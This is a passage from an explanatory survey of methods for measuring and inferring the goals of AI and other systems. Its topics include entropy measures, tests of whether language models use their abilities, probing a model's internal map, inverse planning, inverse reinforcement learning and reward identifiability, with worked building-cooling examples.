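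The measure can't distinguish the controller from the timer, because the two made the same choices in the same situations and so get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations in which the system was observed. They suggest combining it with experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues, but leave that for later work. In the building, an observer could fit the utility function to one month of settings, block the duct, and see how well the function predicts the next month's settings.

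She would also have to hold the choice precision, β, fixed. The measure allows β to be negative, so it counts a mouse that always runs away from the cheese as just as goal-directed as one that always runs towards it. After the blockage, the low setting is the worst of the three, so a timer that always chose it would get a perfect score.

MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on a simulated walker in a 4-by-10 grid. The walker gained 10 points for reaching the far corner, lost 10 on any square of a cliff along the way and 1 elsewhere, and gusts of wind pushed it towards the cliff. The measure's score for the true reward fell from 2.4 when they made one move in ten random to 0.2 when they made half the moves random.

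They then widened the target from one square to four, giving the walker the best policy each time. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies do well on an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the walker was aiming for the target. When they instead used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the walker's behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The walker always went to the nearest target squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did. This is a problem for forecasting, because an observer who adopted the narrower goal would not expect the walker to head for the other target squares if someone closed off the near ones.

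A low score means that the observer lacks evidence of a goal. The goal may be so easy that almost any behaviour achieves it, or she may have measured the outcome too coarsely or measured the wrong outcome. For example, if the controller's only sensor is on the fourth floor and she scores it on how cool it keeps the lobby, she may find little sign of a goal even though the controller is pursuing one efficiently.

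A high score can also mean little, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if its "goal" is to perform exactly those actions. The lookup-table player's goal of following its table is an example. MacDermott and colleagues can exclude such goals by scoring only utility functions over outcomes, such as the position of the mouse, not actions. For the same reason, they see little use in scoring a language model on the text it writes. The observer still has to judge which outcomes to count. The calculation also requires running different policies in the system's environment and may be too slow for large systems.

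### Whether language models use the abilities they have

If a language model does badly at a task, it may have been unable to do better, or it may not have used the abilities it had. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

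Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's skill at measuring would allow 18 cm, and its towers average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gains 2 of the 3 cm that its skill could add. Another builder's ability to reach 19 cm doesn't affect this score.

The tasks used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent, and the instructions explained that repeated readings would help. In one task the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. To find out how well it could do, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower task by a builder who made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks that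 seemed tallest.

In a second task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it had to build the towers step by step while the program replaced a fifth of its moves with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages. The last task combined all of these demands.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. None was fully goal-directed on the two tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several readings, but continued without them. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller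 than any block could be.

An observer who knew the goal in the prompt and how well Gemini measured blocks would have predicted a better tower than it built. The shortfall was fairly regular. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in much the same order when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently each one rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers slightly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

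Another possible explanation for the missing measurements is that developers trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would give them a reason to stop measuring. Everitt and colleagues raise this possibility and compare it to an animal saving energy. Their score therefore measures how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt, and a model with a low score could still be pursuing something else with determination. The results also come from one toy environment and from models that are now well over a year old. Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, because these kept making up the environment's replies.

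### Reading a model's beliefs from inside

A model can also fail because its information about its surroundings is wrong, as the controller's was when it still included blinds that the building no longer had. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors inside GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They asked it to move to a goal square through grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time.

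The first tests looked only at behaviour. On the smallest grids, 97 per cent of the model's steps lay on a shortest route, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. It made no mistakes in open grids, but a third of its steps in mazes were wrong. Rotating the grid, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference. These changes are mild, but the result is still evidence against the model having merely learned a habit such as drifting towards one corner.

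A useless key caused more trouble. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. After Arghal and colleagues removed the door, so that the key did nothing, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. It made mistakes in under 3 per cent of steps in that test, but three quarters of those mistakes led towards the key. In another layout, with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key. A forecast based only on the stated goal would miss this tendency to pick up useless keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys bring progress.

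To find out how the model represented the grid, they trained *probes*, small programs that predict a particular fact from the numbers inside a neural network as it runs. Their probe predicted what stood on each square and was right about 70 per cent of the time. It often missed walls, but on average it placed both the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers then checked each of the model's steps against this decoded map. On average, 58 per cent of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map.

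Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the mistakes come from the model's inaccurate map of the grid and don't show that it lacked the goal. The figure somewhat overstates the support for this, because two of the four directions are often equally good in an open space, so a bad step will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by chance. When they allowed for uncertainty by accepting several possible positions for the model and the goal, the maps explained more of its steps, but accepting more positions makes more steps count as correct.

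They also decoded plans from the model's internal state. A decoder predicted the model's next step correctly 66 per cent of the time from its state just after reasoning and 42 per cent of the time from its state before reasoning, against 25 per cent for a random guess. Predictions of the next five steps were better from the state before reasoning, though they were completely right only 7 per cent of the time. So reasoning seems to make the next step easier to decode but lose some information about later steps.

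If the model uses this map to choose its steps, changing the map should change the steps. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of the model's internal state with the state from a grid in which the model or the goal stood elsewhere. Altering a single layer at the positions where their probes had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, and then only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. The map may therefore be a by-product of whatever the model uses, rather than a cause of its choices. For this reason, *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene on a system, to distinguish the appearance of a goal from mechanisms that store information about one.

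### Vague goals and other agents

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of these methods measure a property of the system. They argue that the methods need a precisely stated goal and that goals outside toy examples are never that precise. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that particular piece, only certain kinds of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tester who scores the mouse on the goal "cheese" will miss these differences, and she could always specify the goal further.

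For forecasting, though, she needs to distinguish two versions of a goal only where they lead to different actions. "Keep the building cool" and "keep the occupied floors cool" give the same forecasts until a floor is empty. If that difference matters, she can clear a floor for an afternoon and watch what the controller does. Each experiment settles one ambiguity, and she won't have time to test them all. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no score for "the goal" settles them all at once.

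The other main example puts two mice in one grid, where each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. If one heads away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and its rival has to work out which. Methods that treat everything around the system as a fixed environment can't represent this interaction. Methods that do represent it have to model each mouse's guesses about the other's guesses, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

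The adaptation test works better than the entropy measure when there are several agents, because Kenton and colleagues designed it to identify more than one at once. It holds one agent's policy fixed and checks how the other responds. An evaluator could test two controllers that share a chiller this way, one at a time. But the proof that the test works assumes that each agent plays its best response to the others, so it doesn't cover a mouse that misjudges its rival.

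Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't remove the difficulty, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Arghal and colleagues' probes had an easier task, because they read the activity of a single model and didn't depend on different networks storing a goal in the same way. The classifiers' failure is therefore more of a concern for anyone who wants one probe that works on every system.

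Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, and that it can't be an objective measure of the system. Dennett would agree that the score describes this fit, but for him, how well a chosen framework predicts the system is still an objective fact. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the scores as practical tools, provided people state the assumptions behind them and use them only where those assumptions fit.

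They would rather watch how systems behave in realistic simulations with several agents, without first deciding what the goals are. They also mention a good argument against this. People keep changing how they use AI systems, so a simulation of today's use may not resemble next year's. A simulated office could easily show what the controller does when a duct is blocked, but only for the tenants and equipment that somebody thought to include.

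## Inferring the goal from observed actions

Sometimes an observer has no candidate goal to test, only a record of what the system did. *Inverse planning* infers a goal from that record by working out which goals would have made the recorded actions likely. It reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a goal and works out what to do.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give the example of a woman who walks down a street, then stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand, or she may be erratic. Her movements alone don't show which explanation is right, so an observer has to rely on assumptions about which goals people tend to have and how reliably they act on them.

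### From one choice to a forecast

Suppose the observer knows that the building's cooling controller weighs energy against discomfort when it picks plan A, B or C, but doesn't know whether its trade-off weight *w* is 2 or 5. She can forecast its behaviour in five steps.

1. She lists the candidate goals. Here there are two, *w* = 2 and *w* = 5.
2. She gives each a *prior*, which is how probable she thinks it is before she has watched anything. She has no reason to favour either, so each gets 0.5.
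3. She decides how a goal turns into actions. She uses the same exponential rule as in the example of the mouse and the cheese, with cost in place of utility, so the probability of each plan is proportional to exp(−β × cost). She sets the choice precision, β, at 0.1.
4. After watching a choice, she applies Bayes' rule. She multiplies each goal's prior by the probability that this goal gave to the plan the controller picked, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
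5. She works out how likely each plan is tomorrow under each goal and averages the two forecasts, counting the more probable goal for more.

Step 3 gives these probabilities:

| Plan | Cost at *w* = 2 | Chance of picking it | Cost at *w* = 5 | Chance of picking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cool early | 40 | 0.28 | 40 | 0.63 |
| B: cool steadily | 52 | 0.09 | 55 | 0.14 |
| C: let it drift | 32 | 0.63 | 50 | 0.23 |

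If the controller picks A, the probability that *w* is 5 becomes

(0.5 × 0.63) / (0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.28) = 0.69

and the chance that it picks A again tomorrow is 0.69 × 0.63 + 0.31 × 0.28 = 0.52. Further days work the same way, with each day's result serving as the next day's prior.

| What she has seen | Probability that *w* = 5 | Forecast that A comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.46 |
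| A once | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| A three times | 0.92 | 0.60 |

The forecast rises more slowly than her confidence in the goal, and it can never pass 0.63, because even a controller with *w* = 5 picks A on only 63 per cent of days. If she knew the goal for certain, a prediction of A would still be wrong on more than a third of days.

Plan B is not the best plan at either weight, but she can still learn from seeing it. It costs 15 more than the best plan at *w* = 5 and 20 more at *w* = 2, so it is a smaller mistake for a controller with the higher weight. Seeing B once raises the probability of *w* = 5 to 0.62.

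### Confidence depends on the assumed precision

The observer's conclusions depend heavily on the precision she assumes, which here is 0.1. A plan that costs 10 more than another is about 2.7 times less likely at a precision of 0.1, and about 22,000 times less likely at a precision of 1. With the same priors, an observer who assumes a precision of 1 will put the probability of *w* = 5 above 0.999 after seeing a single A.

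That confidence may be badly misplaced. Suppose the controller has *w* = 2 and a precision of 0.1, so that it picks A on 28 per cent of days. If the observer starts watching on one of those days and assumes a precision of 1, she will be almost certain that it will pick A again tomorrow, though the true chance is still 28 per cent. If the controller then picks C, her probability for *w* = 5 falls from over 0.999 to 0.12. Such a large swing suggests that she has set the precision too high.

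She can avoid this by treating the precision as unknown too. If she averages over the two weights, the sequence A then C is more than 800 times as likely at a precision of 0.1 as at 1, so two days are enough to reject the higher figure. With a longer record she could estimate the precision quite closely. A statement such as "we are 99.9 per cent sure that the system wants X" is therefore worth little without the precision used to calculate it and some evidence for that precision.

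The precision that fits best also depends on which goals are on the list. Baker and colleagues discovered this by comparing several models with human judgements. They showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving across a grid, 17 squares by 9, with a wall in the middle and three marked places where the dot might be heading. The animation paused partway, and each person rated how likely each destination was. The researchers then made the same inferences with four models:

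| What the model allows | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| One fixed destination | 0.82 |
| One destination, with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 |
| A destination that may change | 0.97 |
| No planning: the dot is heading wherever its last step pointed | 0.96 |

The model with one fixed destination fitted people's ratings best at a precision of 0.5, while the others fitted best at 2 to 2.5. Under that model any detour counts as a mistake, so fitting the ratings required a low precision, which means assuming a traveller who often makes mistakes. An observer whose list of goals is too short will likewise mistake purposeful behaviour for noise.

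The rule about the last step did almost as well as the best model overall, but it failed when the dot went round a wall instead of through a gap that offered a short cut to the lower right corner. People then rated the upper corner nearly twice as likely as the lower one, even though the dot's latest steps fitted both equally well. They had apparently reasoned that a dot heading for the lower corner would have used the gap. If the dot then turned towards the lower corner, people quickly switched to that corner, which the fixed-destination model couldn't do.

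In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path first and then judged where the dot had been heading at an earlier point. The model with changeable destinations again matched their judgments well, with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.57 for the model with a fixed destination. Because the models were compared with human judgments, these results show that people reason about moving dots roughly as Bayes' rule recommends, but they don't establish that the same reasoning correctly identifies the goals of real systems.

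### When there are too many plans to list

The controller has three plans, but a delivery company's software might have billions, too many for the observer to work out a probability for each. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, addressed this problem with existing planning programs, which are good at finding an efficient plan for a stated goal. Their method keeps a goal if at least one of the best plans for it contains the observed actions, and rejects it otherwise.

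This is too strict for anything that makes mistakes. Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the trouble with an agent that wanders from the bottom of an 11-by-11 grid to one of six possible goals without taking a shortest route to any of them. The 2009 method rejects all six. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* they replaced the yes-or-no answer with a probability, which takes two runs of the planner for each candidate goal. The first run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the second finds the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then

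P(observed actions) / P(not those actions) = exp(−β × Δ)

For the controller, the lowest-cost plan that includes picking A has a cost of 40. The lowest-cost alternative has a cost of 32 at *w* = 2 and 50 at *w* = 5, so Δ is 8 and −10. With a precision of 0.1 and equal priors, observing one A raises the probability of *w* = 5 to 0.70, compared with 0.69 in the full calculation. The results differ because the shortcut ignores the higher-cost alternative. The error can be larger when many plans have the same cost. If a goal has four equal-cost plans and only one includes the observed actions, the method gives those actions a probability of 1/2 when it should be 1/4.

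Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem, from spelling words with blocks to detecting computer intrusions. In each test, they hid the goal and revealed some of the actions in a plan to reach it. With 30 per cent of the actions and a planner that always finds an optimal plan, the true goal was among the top-ranked goals at least 93 per cent of the time for every kind of problem. With only 10 per cent of the actions in the word-spelling problems, the true goal was always among the top-ranked goals, but on average six of the 20 goals tied for first place. The planner also took about 20 minutes on each of these problems. A faster planner that stops at the first plan it finds took under a minute, but it never ranked the true goal first on them.

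The method assumes that each action has only one possible result and that the agent and the observer both know the starting situation. Ramírez and Geffner's *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* later relaxed this to cover agents whose actions have uncertain results and who see only part of their surroundings. But the observer must still share the agent's model of the world, apart from the goal, and she can infer the wrong goal if she doesn't. For example, a controller whose model wrongly includes blinds that the building no longer has will usually let the temperature drift, even with *w* = 5. An observer who uses the building's true figures and sees this happen three times will give *w* = 2 a probability of 0.95.

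### Recovering a reward from a record

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions, under which the observed behaviour makes sense. It doesn't need a short list of candidate goals. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out to extract a reward function from behaviour they assumed was optimal. They thought this could help machines learn skills from experts and reveal what a natural system is optimising.

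They first described every reward function for which a given policy is the best one. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, writes the condition out for a reward that depends only on the present situation. For every situation *s* and every alternative action *a*,

Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, observed action) × V(*s*′) ≥ Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × V(*s*′)

Here *s*′ is a situation that might come next, and V(*s*′) is the total reward the system can expect from there if it keeps acting as observed. The observed action must lead to at least as much expected future reward as any other action would. The comparison leaves out the immediate reward because it is the same whichever action the system takes.

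If a controller picks A every day, every *w* of 10/3 or more satisfies the condition. An observer gets a range of weights and can't tell which are more likely. The assumption of optimality also makes the result fragile. If the controller picks C on just one similar day, only *w* = 10/3 satisfies the condition, because A and C tie only at that weight. If it picks B even once, no weight satisfies the condition.

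The *Bayesian* form deals with this by adding a prior over reward functions and a choice precision. It extends the calculation for *w* = 2 and *w* = 5 to a range of weights, or to many weights at once, and gives a probability for each. The observer can use these probabilities to judge how unsure to be when the record is short, although the prior has a large influence on the answer in that case.

The *maximum entropy* form suits a longer record. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues. The observer lists the features that might matter, such as energy and degree-hours, and averages each over the record. The most random behaviour consistent with these averages follows the same exponential rule as before, and she looks for the weights that make the rule reproduce the averages.

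Suppose that over 100 similar days the controller picks A 63 times, B 14 times and C 23 times. On average, it uses 36.8 kWh a day and leaves the rooms too warm by 1.52 degree-hours. If the probability of a plan is proportional to exp(−*a* × energy − *b* × degree-hours), then *a* must be about 0.1 and *b* about 0.5 to match these averages. The precision is *a*, and the trade-off weight is *b*/*a*, or 5. The observer can get both numbers from the record instead of assuming them, but she still has to assume that the controller's choices depend only on the two features on her list.

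A recovered reward can be good enough for matching an expert's performance but not for predicting the expert's behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that learns to perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is enough to build a machine that drives as well as the expert, but predicting what the expert will do on an unfamiliar road depends more on having the right reward.

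Most modern versions store the reward in a neural network, where nobody can read it. GRACE has a language model write the reward as computer code. The program generates several reward functions, scores each on how well it separates an expert's recordings from random ones, shows the language model the cases the code got wrong and prompts it for a better version. Sapora and colleagues used the resulting rewards to train simulated robots. With one of the two language models they tried, the robots did better on three of four body shapes than robots trained with two neural-network methods that had 200 recordings to learn from. An observer can check this kind of code for unexpected aims. But the experiments measured how well the rewards trained new agents, and a reward can train a good agent without matching what the original expert cared about.

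### Predicting without a goal

An observer might be able to predict a system's actions without inferring its goal, by training a program to imitate the recorded actions directly. This is called *behaviour cloning*. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes it as the simplest form of imitation. Training selects the policy π that makes the recorded actions as likely as possible, by maximising the average of log π(action | situation). Behaviour cloning needs only recordings, whereas most methods that infer a reward also need a model of how actions change the situation.

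On familiar days, imitation works as well as inference. After watching a controller with *w* = 2 for 100 days, the observer will have seen it pick C about 63 times, and she can forecast C for tomorrow at 0.63 without knowing why the controller prefers it. Then the owner fits the chiller that halves the energy use of every plan. Plan A now costs 20 and plan C costs 22, so A becomes the best plan. The chance of C falls to 0.35 and the chance of A rises to 0.43. An observer who had inferred the weight could calculate these chances on the day the chiller arrived, but an imitator would keep forecasting C at 0.63 until she had a new record. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed using inferred goals to predict what an agent will do when its constraints change.

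Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, tried something between the two. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows a script. To predict that a pedestrian at a crossing will wait for the green light and then go, nobody needs to know where he is heading. Their method, ROTE, represents an agent as a short computer program:

1. A language model reads a record of the agent's actions and writes 30 or so Python programs that might have produced them.
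2. Each program gets a prior equal to the probability that the language model gave to its text.
3. Bayes' rule raises the programs that predicted the recorded actions and lowers the rest, with a small allowance for error.
4. All the programs run on the present situation, and their predictions count in proportion to their probabilities.

ROTE is inverse planning with programs in place of goals. Jha and colleagues compared it with behaviour cloning, with asking a language model directly for the next action, and with AutoToM, a program that uses a language model to guess an agent's beliefs and goals and then does inverse planning. In one test, agents followed ten scripts for moving coloured blocks around a grid. In another, people acted out the same scripts. In the third, agents run by a language model did chores in a simulated house. The table gives each method's best accuracy across three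 small language models, and the last row gives the accuracy of random guessing.

| Method | Scripted agents, several steps ahead | People, several steps ahead | Household agents, next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| Asking a language model directly | 34% | 18% | 33% |
| AutoToM | 20% | 16% | 5% |
| Random guess | 17% | 17% | 5% |

ROTE also beat behaviour cloning in all three tests. When Jha and colleagues moved a scripted agent to a new grid after 20 steps, ROTE's programs from the original grid still predicted the agent's next ten actions better than any other method, though less well than on the original grid. The record of the agent's behaviour was far too short for ordinary imitation, and the programs apparently captured a rule that also applied on the new grid.

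This result is only weak evidence against inferring goals. AutoToM did no better than chance on two of the three tests, and with two of the three language models it got nothing right, so the method seems to have broken down rather than given inverse planning a fair test. The scripts also favoured ROTE, since seven of the ten were fixed routines, such as walking up to a wall and then back down. Human predictors did better than ROTE at foreseeing aims such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE's programs can also contain goals. One that it wrote for a household robot amounted to "bring the toys to the chairs", which a proponent of inverse planning would accept as an inferred goal.

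Which method to use depends mostly on what the observer can supply.

| Method | What she must supply | What she must assume | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning | A list of goals and a model of the environment | A rule linking costs to choices, with a known or fitted precision | Few goals and few options |
| Plan recognition with a planner | A list of goals and a full description of the possible actions | The agent knows what she knows; cheap plans are much likelier than dear ones | Long plans with many steps |
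| Original inverse reinforcement learning | The system's policy, or many recordings | The system makes no mistakes | Ruling out goals for a nearly perfect system |
| Bayesian form | A prior over rewards | A choice precision | Short records, when she needs to know how unsure to be |
| Maximum entropy form | A list of features that might matter | Nothing outside the list affects choices | Long records with unknown weights |
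| Behaviour cloning | Many recordings | Tomorrow will be like the record | Plenty of data and stable circumstances |
| Short programs (ROTE) | A brief record and a language model that writes code | The system follows a compact routine | Routine behaviour and fast forecasts |

### Language models as observers

People infer goals without doing this arithmetic, and a language model might be able to do the same. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on standard problems in four settings, including building towers of blocks and managing robots on a dock. Each prompt described the possible actions, the starting situation, the candidate goals and some of the agent's actions in order. The model had to give each goal a probability, and its answer counted as correct if no goal got a higher probability than the true one.

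For comparison, the researchers ran a simple program that uses *landmarks*, which are actions an agent must take at some point to reach a given goal. The program favours the goal for which the agent has already completed the largest share of landmarks.

| Observer | Success with 10% of actions | With 50% | With 100% | Goals ranked joint first, with 10% of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 45% | 69% | 99% | 1.3 |
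| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% | 0.1 |

GPT-OSS seems to beat the landmark program on sparse evidence, but only because it named nearly five goals at a time. That is reasonable when evidence is thin, but it doesn't show that GPT-OSS knew the goal more precisely. As the evidence grew, it narrowed its answer to 1.3 goals on average and was nearly always right. GPT-4o also narrowed its answer, but it included the true goal about as often with all the actions as with a tenth of them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relied on general knowledge about which goals are likely (its prior, in Bayesian terms) and failed to combine that knowledge with the evidence.

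The models' written explanations often didn't match their scores. GPT-4o, for instance, would call a block important and then give a high score to a goal that didn't involve it. GPT-5.4 reasoned better but tended to commit to one goal too early. On the dock problems, where the plans were about 50 steps long, it was right only 54 per cent of the time even with every action visible, while GPT-OSS was right 93 per cent of the time. All the models gave less attention to goals in the middle of the list.

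These results may not rank the models' understanding accurately, because they may partly reflect how much work each model did before answering. The prompt asked for scores first and reasons afterwards. GPT-OSS produced between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, most of which must have been reasoning before the answer, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200. Longer output doesn't guarantee a better answer, since Qwen produced even more and often returned nothing usable. But the order might well change if GPT-5.4 could reason at length before scoring. The prompt also didn't mention that some actions might be missing, and several models treated a gap in the record as an impossible sequence.

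All four had an easier job than an observer usually has, because somebody had already written the true goal on the list.

### Which observations tell most

An observation multiplies the odds of one goal against another by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two goals. Seeing A once multiplies the odds of *w* = 5 by 0.63/0.28, or about 2.2. If A had been equally likely under both goals, the ratio would have been 1, and she would have learned nothing.

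One hot day can provide more evidence about *w* than many cool ones. On a cool day when no plan leaves the rooms too warm, *w* doesn't affect any plan's cost, so the observer could watch a whole spring of such days and still give *w* = 5 a probability of 0.50. On a day so hot that every plan needs twice the energy and leaves the rooms too warm by twice as many degree-hours, the differences between the plans' costs double, and observing A once raises the probability of *w* = 5 to 0.84.

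How much an observer learns from an action depends on whether the candidate goals favour different actions. Suppose that she wants to distinguish *w* = 4 from *w* = 8. On the usual hot day, both favour A. A controller with a precision of 1 will nearly always pick A under either weight, so seeing it pick A leaves her probability for each weight at about 0.50. A controller with a precision of 0.1 makes more mistakes, and it would pick C more often with *w* = 4 than with *w* = 8, so seeing it pick A once raises her probability for *w* = 8 to 0.61. When the goals favour the same action, she therefore learns less from a system that chooses more reliably.

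She would do better to wait for a milder day, or arrange one, when letting the temperature drift adds up to only 3 degree-hours instead of 6. If nothing else changes, plan C then has a cost of 32 at *w* = 4 and 44 at *w* = 8, compared with 40 for plan A. Plan C is therefore better at *w* = 4 and plan A at *w* = 8, so a single choice by a precise controller will show which weight it uses.

Baker and colleagues' maze experiment shows the same thing. While the dot was going around a solid wall, it was on the shortest route to both right-hand corners, so people couldn't tell which corner was its goal. They could tell once it took its first step past the wall. When the wall had a gap, the earlier steps were informative too, because the routes to the two corners split sooner.

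An action can make one goal more probable than others even when it is consistent with all of them. Ramírez and Geffner imagine an agent that can move only up, down, left or right, with one goal straight above it and others above and to either side. The agent first moves up, which is on a shortest route to every goal. But only the goal straight above requires a shortest route to start that way, since the others have equally short routes that start sideways. The goal straight above therefore becomes the most probable. An observer who only rules out goals that don't fit the action would miss this, because the move fits every goal.

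All of this works only if the candidate goals would lead to different actions in some situation that the observer can see. Some pairs of goals lead to the same actions in every situation, so no record of behaviour, however long, can distinguish them.

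## Why several goals fit the same behaviour

Suppose two controllers cool identical buildings. One minimises energy use, and the other minimises the electricity bill. To get through a hot day, each can either cool the building during the day, which takes 35 kWh, or cool it in advance at night, which takes 45 kWh because some of the cold leaks away before anyone arrives. At a flat price of $0.20 per kWh, cooling by day costs $7.00 and cooling at night costs $9.00, so both controllers cool by day. An observer could watch them for years at this price without finding out which controller has which goal.

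Then the electricity company starts charging $0.30 by day and $0.10 by night. Cooling by day now costs $10.50 and cooling at night costs $4.50. The bill-saver switches to cooling at night, while the energy-saver keeps cooling by day.

A smaller change in price might not have distinguished the two controllers. The bill-saver switches to cooling at night only when the night price is below 35/45, or about 78 per cent, of the day price. At $0.20 by day and $0.18 by night, cooling would cost $8.10 at night and $7.00 by day, so both controllers would still cool by day.

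A third controller minimises the reading on the electricity meter. It behaves like the energy-saver under both tariffs, because the meter normally records the energy used. To tell the two apart, the observer needs a situation in which the reading differs from the energy used. This would arise if the meter developed a fault and counted only half of the energy used at night.

| Situation | Energy-saver | Bill-saver | Meter-minimiser |
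|---|---|---|---|
| Flat price of $0.20 | Day (35 kWh against 45) | Day ($7.00 against $9.00) | Day (35 against 45) |
| $0.30 by day, $0.10 by night | Day (35 kWh against 45) | Night ($4.50 against $10.50) | Day (35 against 45) |
| Flat price of $0.20, faulty meter | Day (35 kWh against 45) | Night ($4.50 against $7.00) | Night (22.5 against 35) |

The faulty meter also changes what the bill-saver does, because the company calculates the bill from the reading. So the observer needs both the new tariff and the faulty meter to tell all three apart. An energy-saver that learned about energy only from the meter would also change its behaviour. The observer would need to give it a second, accurate sensor to find out that it was trying to save energy, as with the wall thermometer.

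### Rewards that no choice can separate

These tests work because the three goals lead to different behaviour in some situations. Other rewards are harder to exclude. Ng and Russell, who set out the original form of inverse reinforcement learning, pointed out that a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour, because if a system gets the same reward whatever happens, every action is optimal.

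An observer can reject the constant reward if she assumes that the system chooses by the exponential rule from the earlier examples. Under that rule, a system with a constant reward picks at random, so it would have about a one in a million chance of choosing daytime cooling 20 times in a row. But some changes to a reward don't alter even the system's pattern of mistakes.

One of these is *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus when the system reaches certain situations and takes the bonus back when it leaves them:

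new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

Here Φ is the size of the bonus attached to each situation. The discount rate, γ, is a number just below 1 by which the system multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Suppose the energy-saver's discount rate is 0.99 and someone attaches a bonus worth 2,000 kWh to having a cold building at dawn. Cooling at night earns 0.99 × 2,000 = 1,980 when dawn comes. One step later the building warms up and the energy-saver loses 2,000, which it discounts to 1,980. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the energy-saver behaves as it would have without the bonus.

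Another such change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose half of all days are hot and the rest are mild. The penalty for cooling at night might be 45 whatever the weather, or it might be 15 before a mild day and 75 before a hot one. Both average 45, so a controller with either penalty will cool by day, when the penalty is 35. In a climate where three quarters of days are mild, the average night penalty stays at 45 for the first controller but falls to 30 for the second, so only the second will switch to cooling at night.

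*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about a system's goals each kind of evidence leaves, even with unlimited data. An observer can watch what the system does, and may also be able to collect comparisons, in which someone judges which of two recorded runs is better.

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
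|---|---|
| Choices of a system that always takes a best action | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| Choices that follow the exponential rule | Shaping, and moving reward between possible results |
| Comparisons of complete runs, with mistakes | Shaping that gives every starting point the same bonus, and the reward for steps nobody can reach |
| Comparisons of parts of runs, with mistakes | Only the reward for impossible steps |
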